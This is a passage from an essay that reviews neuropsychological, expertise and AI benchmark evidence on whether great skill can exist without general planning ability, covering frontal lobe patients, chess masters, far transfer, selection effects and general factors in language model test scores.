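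### Lost planning or lost intelligence?

These patients may have become less intelligent after all. Many intelligence tests rely partly on vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can keep even when they get worse at solving new problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that researchers have explained the normal IQs of some frontal patients this way. EVR's excellent scores might then partly reflect what he had learned before the operation.

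Duncan, María Roca and their colleagues tested how much of the executive impairment after frontal injuries comes from lower fluid intelligence. For example, if patients score one standard deviation below healthy people on fluid intelligence, and fluid intelligence correlates at 0.6 with card sorting within each group, then lower fluid intelligence alone should reduce their card sorting scores by about 0.6 standard deviations. If they score 1.2 standard deviations lower, half of the impairment needs another explanation.

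Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, say that fluid intelligence entirely accounted for the frontal patients' deficits in card sorting, verbal fluency (listing as many words of a certain kind as possible) and a test of alternating between numbers and letters. But in a 2010 study, the group found that it did not fully explain failures on the Hotel Task, which is modelled on the Six Elements test and requires people to divide their time among several jobs in running a hotel. So the planning problem that remains after accounting for fluid intelligence is much like the one Shallice and Burgess described, a difficulty with organising several open-ended tasks without prompts.

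Lower fluid intelligence does not always account for the whole deficit. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.30 below them on verbal fluency. Even if the two tests correlated perfectly, the difference in fluid intelligence would explain only about a third of the fluency deficit. Patients with damage on the left did worse than those with damage on the right, so some of the rest may be a problem with language rather than control.

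Whether frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence seems to depend on where it is. One group found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on matrix puzzles. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues examined 80 patients and found that only damage to certain areas towards the back and upper middle of the frontal lobes, and in the middle of the parietal lobes, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. EVR's injury was lower down, so his fluid intelligence may well have survived, although this is an inference rather than a test result.

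*An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function revealed by lesion mapping* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues, 2012) reports a much closer connection between intelligence and executive function. The participants were 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War. Their scores for general intelligence (g) and executive function correlated at 0.87, so they shared 76% of their variance. In a model that allowed for measurement error, g explained all the variation in executive function. Both scores depended on much the same network of frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left. The main exception was an area at the very front of the left frontal lobe, where damage was associated with worse executive function but not with lower g.

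This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the possibility of a highly intelligent person who can't plan. The executive tests were short and structured, such as card sorting, and none resembled an afternoon of errands. The test closest to planning, a tower puzzle similar to the Tower of London, had the lowest loading on g of all 18 tests, at 0.44, so g explained only about 19% of the variance in tower scores. Poor tower scores also had no significant association with damage to any particular part of the brain. However, the puzzle may be a poor measure of planning. The correlation of 0.87 also partly reflects differences in ability that the veterans must have had before they were wounded.

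Studies of this kind also miss many of the worst injuries. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* reports leaving out 78 patients, 60 of them because they could not cope with the tests. Most of those 60 had very large frontal injuries. Leaving such people out probably makes abilities look more separable than they are, because the results don't include people who lost nearly all of them.

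### What injuries reveal about g

Statistical tests on people's scores can't determine whether a common cause produces g. Injuries might help, because competing explanations of g predict different effects on other abilities when one ability is damaged. Protzko and Colom (2021) compared the explanations this way in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*.

Mutualism is the theory that abilities become correlated by helping each other grow. If abilities still need that help after an injury, damage to one should do some harm to all the others. In the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, which had sixteen abilities, the average ability levelled off at 12. If an injury then destroyed one ability completely, and the others still needed its help, each of the remaining fifteen would fall from 12 to 10.

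Protzko and Colom argue that damage to a limited part of the cortex causes local deficits, not global ones. They conclude that the evidence is inconsistent with both mutualism and process-sampling models, such as Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory. In their view, the best-supported explanations are a version of Thomson's theory of many small processes and bifactor models, in which each test depends on g and also on a specific ability that is independent of g. An injury can then destroy the specific ability without affecting g, so local deficits do not refute a common cause that the injury left intact.

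The argument against mutualism seems hasty, because local damage is evidence only against a version in which adult abilities still depend on each other. If they no longer do, the other fifteen abilities would stay at 12 after the injury.

Some injuries outside the cortex have broad effects. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* compares 20 people with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, with 42 people who had damage of similar size elsewhere. Damage to one part of the thalamus was the most likely to impair many abilities at once. This suggests that many abilities share some mechanisms. It doesn't contradict Protzko and Colom, who were writing about the cortex.

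A larger study has since given bifactor models some support. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, analysed 473 patients with brain damage and found that a bifactor model fitted their scores better than a model with several correlated abilities and no g. When they removed the influence of g, the brain areas linked to language, memory, spatial ability and processing speed became more distinct. Bifactor models are flexible and often fit well, so the better fit is only modest evidence that g is a real cause. The study also did not treat planning as a separate ability. If planning depends on something separate from g, an injury could remove the ability to plan without making a person less intelligent in other ways, which is one possible explanation of EVR's case.

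### Double dissociations without separate parts

EVR and the patients of Shallice and Burgess show at most that planning can be impaired while skill is spared. A double dissociation would also require patients with the reverse pattern, and even a double dissociation would not prove that the brain has separate parts for skill and planning.

David Plaut showed this with an artificial neural network in 1995, in *Double dissociation without modularity*. The network learned to produce the meanings of written words, some concrete, like "chair", and others abstract, like "truth". Each meaning was a set of features, and Plaut gave concrete words more of them, on the theory that people know more about a chair than about truth. The network had feed-forward connections, which carried information from the spelling towards the meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed information back so that the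 features of a meaning could reinforce each other.

Concrete words had more features to reinforce, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the network became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he damaged the recurrent connections, the reverse happened. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, point out that by the usual reasoning these results would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but the network had no such modules.

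A double dissociation can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 copies of such a network are damaged at random, and the difference between their scores on two tasks follows a bell curve. About 23 copies will be at least two standard deviations worse than average on the first task relative to the second, and about 23 will be at least that much worse on the second relative to the first. A researcher who published only the most extreme cases would seem to have found two mechanisms.

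Modellers disagree about how far these results extend. Some argue that no valid double dissociation occurs in a network that truly spreads its work across all its connections, and Plaut's network did have two sets of connections with different roles. The psychologist Nick Chater thinks that double dissociations cannot reveal the structure of the mind reliably as a general rule, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, using other evidence. For planning, the group studies of ventromedial damage provide such evidence. They make it less likely that EVR was just an extreme case.

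A mind can be brilliant and plan badly if its other abilities still work when planning fails, even if planning has no module of its own. Plaut's result makes it harder to get from a patient with such a mind to a design for a safe machine. A developer might be able to leave planning out if it were a separate part. But if planning depends on connections that other abilities also use, there may be no such part to leave out, even though damage in the right place can still ruin planning.

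### Keeping a skill and acquiring one

Removing planning from a trained AI model would be like a brain injury, but training a model that never learns to plan is more like a developmental disorder. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, used neural networks to compare the two. They found that the same kind of model could behave very differently depending on whether they damaged it before or after training. If the damage comes first, the rest of the network learns around it and may end up organised differently from a normal network with one part missing.

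Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith use the English past tense as an example. Some researchers report that children with specific language impairment have particular trouble with regular forms such as "walked", and that children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have trouble with irregular ones such as "went". The psychologist Steven Pinker took this as evidence for separate mechanisms, one for applying the rule and one for remembering exceptions. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith object that his reasoning assumes everything apart from the impaired mechanism developed as it does in other children, an assumption they call Residual Normality. They consider it unlikely in many cases, because the rest of a simple network often compensated or changed in their simulations.

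Defenders of the usual approach reply that researchers can identify what is wrong with someone's mind now without knowing whether an injury, a gene or bad schooling caused it. That may be reasonable for describing a patient, but anyone who hopes to train a brilliant machine that plans badly needs to know how such a mind could develop. McClelland and Lupyan agree with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith about developmental disorders, but they think double dissociations are unreliable evidence of separate mechanisms in injured adults too.

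Abilities may also become separate only through development. Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?*, argues that the specialised systems for faces and language in adult brains could be a result of development rather than its starting point. The same could be true of planning and a technical skill. A student might need to plan to choose problems, organise years of study and drop methods that fail, but later use the skill with little planning. An injury at 50 that damaged planning and spared the skill would show that the two are separable, but the same injury at five might have prevented the skill from developing.

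EVR had 35 years to develop his abilities before he became unable to manage his life. Savants are more relevant to how a skill develops, since many acquire theirs while already impaired in other ways, but researchers have seldom tested savants' planning directly.

People with frontal damage since childhood provide a better, though still imperfect, test. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes GC, an eight-year-old with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes. GC's language, memory and sense of direction were considerably preserved, but executive control and abstract thinking were impaired. Another patient suffered frontal damage early in life. As an adult, she made no plans for her future and could not keep the jobs that other people arranged for her.

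These cases suggest that a child can acquire some complex abilities, including language, without normal executive control. But nearly every child learns to speak, with much help from adults, and neither GC nor the woman had an outstanding skill. A better test would be whether someone who lost the ability to plan in infancy could still become an excellent mathematician. None of the patients described here became one, but this is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because both such injuries and excellent mathematicians are rare.

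## Experiments and long-term studies of experts

Patients like EVR can show which abilities remain when planning is impaired. Studies of experts are more useful for finding out what a skill consists of and how far it carries over to other tasks.

### What a chess master has learned

Psychologists have studied chess more than almost any other skill, partly because they can measure players' ability so well. The Elo system rates players by their tournament results. Beginners usually have ratings below 800 and experts above 2,000. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent in games between them.

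In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. The masters considered better moves, not more of them, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet later found that stronger players also look further ahead when a position is hard enough. De Groot also showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could do this almost perfectly.

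In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. Some of these positions came from halfway through an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he could not get the sense of them. With nine calmer positions, he got 81% of the pieces right, the club player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine from games he knew, but remembered those hardly any better than the others.

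Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. After White castles, for example, the king often stands near the corner with a rook beside it and three pawns in front. A beginner has to remember five pieces and their squares, but a master remembers one familiar arrangement. If short-term memory holds about five items, and a master can recall more than 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces.

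Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the pauses between placing one piece and the next to find where each chunk ended. They also had the players copy positions that stayed in full view. Pieces that a player put down after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so the researchers treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

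The best-known part of the experiment used boards with randomly placed pieces. All three players did worse on these than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. For two decades, textbooks reported that experts lose their superiority completely when the material is meaningless.

The claim that skill makes no difference on random boards was an overstatement. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments with random boards, and the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about once in 600 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only one player at each level. The advantage is small, however. With an extra 400 Elo points, players recall about one more piece on a random board, compared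 with five on a real one. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found a similar advantage in other fields.

The correction supports the idea of chunks. A player who knows tens of thousands of small patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance, and Gobet and Simon's computer simulation of this did better on random boards as it learned more chunks. The result is harder to explain if a master's memory depends on grasping the position's overall meaning, since a random position has none.

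So a chess master's foresight rests largely on knowledge that is useless away from the board. This supports the hope that a machine could be brilliant at only one thing. But the patterns a master has learned help because similar positions keep coming up, and Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act will not resemble anything the machine has safely done before.

### Far transfer

Learning chess might teach people something more general, such as thinking before they act. This would be far transfer, in which learning one task helps with very different ones. In near transfer, it helps with closely related tasks, as geometry might help with calculus. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If they were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

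Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training. Children who had the training did somewhat better on tests of thinking and on schoolwork. But the benefit was smaller in better-designed experiments, and Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

The comparison group is the most important feature of the design. A child who takes up chess at school also gets a new teacher, extra attention and a break from ordinary lessons, any of which might help. In a good experiment, an active control group gets all of this with a different activity. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, reports that far transfer is close to zero in comparisons with active control groups, whether the training is in working memory, video games or music. There have been too few such experiments on chess for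 a firm conclusion, but the results so far also suggest little or no far transfer. In the larger of two experiments in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, 233 children had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts, or neither. The three groups did about equally well at mathematical problems afterwards.

Training that aims to improve general abilities doesn't seem to help with particular skills either. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 review, reaches that conclusion about athletes who do perceptual or cognitive exercises in the hope of playing better.

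These results are some evidence against the idea that demanding tasks share general methods, which people learn by practising any of them. The evidence is stronger because many of the studies are of children, who presumably have more general methods left to learn than adults. But 25 hours is very little, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to train to grandmaster level, so the experiments can't rule out that ten years of serious study changes how someone thinks about other things. Most of them also measured schoolwork, memory or reasoning rather than planning.

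Josef Unterrainer and his colleagues tested the question more directly by giving the Tower of London, the puzzle with coloured beads and pegs, to chess players and non-players. In 2006 they reported that the chess players solved more of the problems but took much longer over them. In 2011 they repeated the comparison, once with time limits and once without, and the chess players had no advantage either time, although they said they were more motivated. The first result may therefore have come from effort rather than ability. On this evidence, chess players, who look many moves ahead in their own game, are no better than other people at looking five moves ahead in the bead puzzle, though the groups were small.

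### How much intelligence an expert needs

Chess doesn't make people more intelligent, but intelligence may still make them better at chess. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. On average, chess skill correlated at about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. In a correction to the paper, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) fixed a mistake in how they had adjusted for several results from the same people, which lowered the average to 0.22. At that level, differences in these abilities account for about 5% of the variance in chess skill. After the correction, the correlations with acquired knowledge and mental speed were no longer statistically significant.

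The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill seems to weaken as players improve. After the correction, it was 0.33 among players without an official ranking but only 0.10 among ranked players. This fits the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that experts' acquired knowledge gradually lets them work around the limits of their general abilities. However, nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children. The researchers also measured skill by rating in the ranked group and mostly by a chess test in the unranked group. Any of these differences might explain the weaker correlation among ranked players.

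Chess players can be much more intelligent than average as a group even if IQ correlates only weakly with skill among them. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the average was 120.5. The weak correlation therefore doesn't mean that chess attracts or rewards people of every level of intelligence.

Go players are better evidence that expertise can be separate from general intelligence. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes two brain-imaging studies in which elite Korean players had average IQs of about 93, roughly eight points below the comparison groups. These players excelled at a game that was long the standard example of one too deep for computers. However, the two studies included only 33 elite players, who had about a year less education than the comparison groups, which may have lowered their scores. In a larger study of 263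 Go players, fluid intelligence correlated at about 0.2 to 0.3 with the ability to choose good moves, and the correlations did not differ significantly between beginners and professionals.

Ordinary jobs follow a different pattern from chess. In a sample of 16,058 American workers, intelligence test scores still correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.20 among those with more than ten years in the job, or at 0.29 after statistical corrections. Hambrick and colleagues conclude that the evidence from games, music and sport is too patchy to show whether intelligence matters less among the highly skilled, but that it clearly still matters at work.

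### The racetrack study

The best-known evidence that people can reason in very complicated ways without a high IQ comes from gamblers. In 1986 Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker published *A Day at the Races*, a study of 30 people who regularly went to harness races, in which each horse pulls a driver in a light cart.

The racegoers first studied the facts about the horses in ten real races and predicted the odds at the close of betting. This meant predicting how other people would bet, which is related to predicting the winner but not the same. Fourteen racegoers did this well enough to count as experts, and the other 16 served as the comparison group.

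The racegoers then compared 50 pairs of horses. One horse was the same in every pair, while the facts about the other changed. Ceci and Liker used the odds each person gave to work out which facts mattered to him and how he combined them. The experts let the importance of one fact depend on others, which is harder than giving each fact a fixed weight and adding up the results. For instance, a slow finish should count less against a horse that had to run wide around the last bend. Some of the racegoers who reasoned like this had low IQs. The average IQ was 100.8 for the experts and 99.3 for the non-experts.

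Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry objected in 1988 that the groups were too small and the measures too unreliable to show that IQ was irrelevant. According to Hambrick and colleagues, Detterman and Spry reanalysed how often people picked the right horse as favourite and found that it correlated with IQ at 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the non-experts. Correcting for unreliable measurement changed these figures to 0.59 and −0.42.

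Their own figures are no more certain than the ones they criticised. With 14 people, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. If IQs in the two groups vary as much as they do in the population, the true difference in average IQ could easily be ten points in either direction. The study supports the claim that people of ordinary measured intelligence can learn to combine many facts in complicated ways after years of practice at one thing, but it can't show that IQ is unrelated to skill at the track.

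*A day at the stock market*, a sequel by Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn, reports that such knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar situations until somebody points out the similarities. Yudkowsky's red-car driver would not have needed such help with a blue car. But a hint was enough, and Ngo had suggested that people could fill in the gaps in an AI that was not very general. A reasoner that needs someone else to notice when its methods apply could be both useful and limited. Nobody tested the racegoers on planning, and they may have managed their lives well.

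### Routine and adaptive expertise

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew a distinction between routine and adaptive experts that helps make sense of these results. Routine experts solve familiar kinds of problem quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the problem is different.

Hatano's examples of routine expertise included abacus masters, who practise until they can calculate by picturing the beads. The best could repeat about 15 digits after hearing them once, but had ordinary memories for letters or the names of fruit. Their skill is narrow, like a calendar savant's, and came from years of practice with a limited range of material.

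Experts can depend on the usual rules even in games that seem to demand constant thought. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Renaming the suits did little lasting harm to their play. Another change affected who starts each round of cards, which is normally the winner of the previous one. When the researchers had the person who had played the lowest card start instead, the experts' play suffered more than the novices' did. Much of the experts' planning apparently relied on the normal rules of bridge.

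Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave chess players positions with a well-known winning method and a quicker but less familiar one. The familiar method stopped many strong players from seeing the better one, and lowered their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, which is some evidence that great skill includes flexibility, though only within chess.

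How routine the work is may also explain why intelligence continues to matter in many jobs. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed that people come to do a task automatically when its rules and materials stay the same, so general ability matters less, but that ability should continue to matter if the rules and materials keep changing. The evidence is mixed. Hambrick and colleagues report that the correlation between intelligence and performance fell with experience in simple jobs, as the theory predicts, but rose slightly in jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition, where it should also have fallen.

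Knowledge can make up for a lack of ability even in parts of science. In one study, 67 people with varying geological experience walked over a stretch of land and mapped the bedrock beneath it from what they could see. Spatial ability helped those who knew little geology but made no difference to the accuracy of those who knew a lot.

A routine expert is roughly what a developer wants from a narrow AI, excellent at its job and helpless outside it. But research on an unsolved problem is not routine. An adaptive expert, who can cope with new problems in one field, is somewhere between a routine expert and someone who is adaptive in general. The experiments with bridge and the abacus don't test whether a person or a machine can be highly adaptive in science without being adaptive in general, which is close to what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

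### Eminent scientists and gifted children

Laboratory studies of expertise also seldom include people who have discovered anything. According to *Mathematical expertise*, researchers typically count anyone who has studied mathematics at university as an expert, because mathematics has nothing like the Elo rating in chess. A few studies have looked at people with much greater achievements.

Around 1950 the American psychologist Anne Roe studied 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States, whom she chose with the help of other scientists in their fields. She interviewed them at length and gave them unusually difficult tests of verbal, spatial and mathematical ability. By her rough conversion, the median scores were equivalent to IQs of about 166 for verbal ability, 137 for spatial and 154 for mathematical. The physicists did not take the mathematical test because it was too easy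 for them.

The scientists' abilities were uneven, both across the group and within individuals. The anthropologists, for example, did very well on the verbal test but worse than the other groups on the spatial one. Still, the weaker abilities were mostly strong by ordinary standards, and the lowest verbal score was equivalent to an IQ of about 121. Roe was most struck by how completely these people were absorbed in their work. Many spent their evenings and weekends on it for decades.

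Roe looked back at the lives of people who were already eminent, but in 1971 Julian Stanley began a study at Johns Hopkins University that followed children as they grew up, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Researchers gave the SAT, a test for university applicants, to children of 13 or younger, and tracked more than 2,300 whose scores were in the top 1% for their age.

Differences in ability still mattered within this group. Hambrick and colleagues cite a comparison of people at the 99.9th percentile with people at the 99.1st, a gap of only about 11 points on an IQ scale. The higher scorers were about five times as likely to have published in a scientific or technical journal and about three times as likely to hold a patent.

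The balance between a child's abilities mattered as well as their level. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow subtracted the participants' verbal scores from their mathematical ones. Those whose mathematical score was much higher were more likely to earn patents and publish in science, while those with the opposite pattern were more likely to write books or work in the humanities. So uneven abilities are common among people who go on to do original work, and help to predict what kind of work they do. But these people were good in their weaker area and excellent in their stronger one, so they are not a model for a machine that can do science but can't plan.

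### Whether anyone measured planning

Roe used interviews, ability tests and inkblots. The gifted children took tests of mathematical and verbal reasoning and later answered questions about their interests, careers and lives. Neither study included anything like the Six Elements or Multiple Errands tests, which the patients with frontal injuries failed.

The careers of the people in these studies are indirect evidence about their ability to plan. Someone who spends 20 years getting from a doctorate to a patent has pursued a distant goal and has probably dropped some approaches that failed, so it's unlikely that most of these people were very poor at planning in general. But their careers don't show that they planned well outside work, and supervisors, employers and families may have done some of the planning for them.

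Studies of executive functions in experts are rare and small. Hambrick and colleagues mention a Swedish study of 25 elite footballers in which design fluency, the invention of patterns under rules, correlated at 0.54 with the number of goals a player scored. In another study, 24 private pilots flew a simulator for 45 minutes. Those with better reasoning kept closer to their course, but inhibition, switching and updating made no significant difference. With so few people, the differing results are only weak evidence of a contradiction, and neither study provides much evidence about planning.

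The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote about 1,500 papers while living out of a suitcase, and friends looked after his money and much else. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, is supposed to have forgotten that his family had moved, gone back to the old address, and asked a girl in the street where the Wieners lived, without recognizing her as his daughter. His daughter said that he never forgot who his children were, but that the rest of the story was close to the truth.

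People retell stories about impractical mathematicians because they are funny, and rarely tell stories about mathematicians who handle everyday tasks well. The stories also leave the cause unclear. Erdős may have been unable to run a household, or he may have found it boring and had friends who were willing to do it for him. He traveled constantly and worked with about 500 co-authors, often bringing each of them a problem that suited them, which suggests that he could plan for the things he cared about.

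### Selection into a profession

Better measurements of successful people would still be affected by selection, because people do not become professional mathematicians at random. Selection can distort the relationship between abilities in two ways.

The simpler effect of selecting people by intelligence is that most of the range is left out. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.5 with how well people would do in some profession if everyone tried it, and the profession admits only the most intelligent tenth of the population. Among those admitted, the correlation will be about 0.23. Intelligence matters as much as before, but the people who remain differ much less in it. The same effect lowers correlations in studies of only high or only low scorers, though less strongly.

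The restricted range of intelligence among scientists may partly explain why intelligence often seems unrelated to success in science. Hambrick and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.05 between IQ and citation counts among 224 biochemists, and correlations of 0.04 to 0.10 among 6,300 people with doctorates. A very large meta-analysis of the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, found a correlation of 0.15 with later citations, or 0.20 after corrections, including one for restricted range. Studies that follow gifted children avoid some of this problem, because the researchers tested the children years before any of them had chosen a career or failed at one.

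Selection can also make two helpful traits look like opposites. Suppose a mathematics department scores applicants from 0 to 10 for talent and for planning, and hires only those whose scores add up to at least 14. Anyone hired with a 4 for planning must have a 10 for talent, while someone with a 9 for planning may have only a 5. A visitor would notice that the most disorganised people were among the most brilliant, and might conclude that disorganisation goes with genius.

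The effect can be large. The table assumes that both traits follow the bell curve and that a profession takes the people with the highest total of the two.

| Correlation between talent and planning in the population | Correlation among the top 10% | Correlation among the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| 0.3 | −0.52 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.55 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | −0.29 |

Real professions also select for luck, money and interest, which would make the negative correlations weaker. But selection seems to have produced a negative correlation among young chess players. In an elite group that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied in 2007, IQ correlated with chess skill at −0.51, and the more intelligent boys had practised less. A child can get into such a group through intelligence or through practice, so those who have less of one tend to have more of the other. Burgoyne and colleagues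 found that this one result lowered the average correlation between full IQ and chess skill from 0.24 to 0.10.

Nearly everyone in the profession can be good at planning despite a negative correlation of this kind. In the table's third row, where talent and planning correlate at 0.5 in the population, the top 10% average about 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean in planning. Mathematicians whose colleagues joke about how disorganised they are may be disorganised only in comparison with those colleagues.

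Studies of successful experts also miss some of the people who would best show that brilliance and very poor planning can go together. A person with extraordinary mathematical talent who could not plan at all would probably fail to finish a degree, and so would never appear in a study of mathematicians. These studies therefore can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

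## Tests of AI systems

Researchers can put thousands of questions to the same AI system without tiring it, and can train a new one with some of the usual training data left out. Doing the equivalent with people would be impossible or cruel. AI systems could therefore provide better evidence than savants, patients or experts on whether high skill can exist without general planning. But many of the studies so far only test whether scores on different tests correlate, as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

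### A general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They started with 3,862 models from a list published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left out the rest mainly because they were near-copies. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

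Part of the difference comes from measurement. People get tired and have bad days, which adds error to their scores and lowers the correlations. The models' tests were also long, with a median of about 300 questions. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

The tests were also similar to one another, and none of them was spatial. Ilić and Gignac had sorted them into four abilities, but the scores did not fit those groups. One test, HellaSwag, describes an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to pick the most likely continuation. Ilić and Gignac classified this test as fluid reasoning, but its scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with a set of mathematics problems that they had also classified as fluid reasoning. If the tests don't measure fluid reasoning well, the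 study can't show much about planning either.

A sample of 591 models also differs from a sample of 591 people. Many developers train an existing model a little further, so a large sample can contain many closely related models. Half of the models in this sample were small, with no more than about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, where Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. One of the researchers, Andrew Conway, had helped to develop process overlap theory. The three factors were roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. However, comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, and the statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with only 29 models.

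*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger and more recent sample of 156 models. A single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, and each benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. So models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even more than people do.

### Size, training data and release dates

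Abilities can be separable even if they share a general factor. Large supermarkets stock more kinds of cheese than small ones, and also more kinds of light bulb, so a survey of enough shops would find a strong general factor in the range of goods they stock. But any of those shops could stop selling light bulbs and still stock as many kinds of cheese.

Language models differ in size far more than human brains do. The largest model in Burnell's sample had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. If larger models are better at both arithmetic and history, scores in the two subjects will correlate even if each model uses entirely different parameters for each subject.

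*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics tests, for example, should correlate more closely with each other than either does with a history test. If they don't, there is little reason to talk about mathematical ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 short reasoning tasks and concluded that the general factor in their scores is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

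The results support this only in part. The tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the average was 0.48, still about as high as the usual figure in people. Size can't be the whole explanation, because it accounted for 52% of the variance on the task it predicted best and 12% on the task it predicted worst. By a rough calculation, even if size had predicted every task as well as the best one, it would by itself produce correlations of only about 0.52, below the observed 0.64.

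Kearns also reports that the dominant factor split into several in a better statistical model, which took account of size. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared in the ordinary analysis, while the three largest factors in the new one explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But the new analysis also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which makes sense because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The curve seems to have caused the split, since a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

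Kearns may still be right in a broader sense, because the number of parameters is only one part of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly if one trained on ten times as much text, and the extra text would probably improve most of its scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that the models train on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A developer who collects more of this text gets more mathematics, law and history at once. Few developers would train a large model on mathematics and leave out almost everything else, so surveys include few models that could show whether the abilities can be separated. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. The correlations therefore exist partly because developers mostly want models that are good at everything.

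Release dates have a similar effect, since later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the entries were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Among these 19, a single component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, it still explained 77%.

Krakauer thinks that AI models' abilities have recently become less correlated. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If so, the models resemble people, whose abilities are less strongly correlated at higher levels of ability, according to Spearman's law of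 diminishing returns. But with only four models, the main component has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result completely. Krakauer accepts that there are too few models to confirm the change.

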